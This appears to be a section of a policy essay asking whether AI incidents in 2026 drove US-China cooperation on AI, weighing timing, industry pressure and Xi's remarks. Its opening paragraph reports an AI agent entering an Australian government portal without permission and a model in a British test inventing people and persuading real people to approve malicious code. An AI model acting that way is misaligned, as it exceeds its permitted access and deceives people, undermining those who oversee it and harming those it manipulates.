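### Did the incidents of 2026 move governments?

In early 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh predicted that a serious security incident might revive cooperation, even between rivals. Several incidents followed in 2026, though none was a catastrophe. In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without permission. In August it emerged that, during a British test, an Anthropic model had invented people and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code.

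These events plausibly influenced diplomacy. The American and Chinese governments agreed on their channel a few weeks after the August disclosure and set it up specifically for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* connects the agreement with public fears about AI acting without human oversight, and describes how both governments at first criticised proposals to restrict AI development and then softened their language.

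Besides the incidents, pressure also came from people in the AI industry. The researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei then called for stricter regulation of frontier AI, and Amodei argued that this would require cooperation with China. The effect of the incidents is difficult to separate from the effect of prominent people talking about them.

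The timing also means these incidents can't explain why the United States and China decided to talk. In May, before the Australian breach, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue. By 21 July, officials were already planning to discuss frontier models in September, but the British test did not become public until August. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, according to the technology publication Information Age.

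American domestic policy had also begun to change earlier. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to some frontier models before release. The order rules out compulsory licensing and puts the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge. That choice of agencies suggests the administration was already worried about what new models could do to computer networks.

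Xi's public remarks only partly fit the incidents. In September he proposed that the two countries "guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", which describes people using a model to do harm. In the Australian and British cases, the models themselves did things nobody asked them to do. His calls to keep AI under human control come closer to that problem, but Chinese leaders had other reasons for such language, including concern about military AI.

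The incidents probably affected what the governments agreed more than whether they talked. The dialogue was planned in May and could have produced only another exchange of views. By the end of September it had also produced an incident channel, and in October Trump's AI task force demanded incident reports from developers. Both measures respond to the kind of event that had been in the news all summer.

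After an incident, a government alarmed by what a model can do may restrict other countries' access to it. The White House's request to hold models back from Britain's testers became public in the month after AISI disclosed its own accident, though no official has linked the two.

Compared with all this, the summit declarations have had little visible influence. The September passages on AI mention neither Bletchley nor Paris. The NSA and the NCSC issued their December warnings in response to a discovery that could expose their own secrets. The discovery would have been just as urgent if both governments had signed in Paris.
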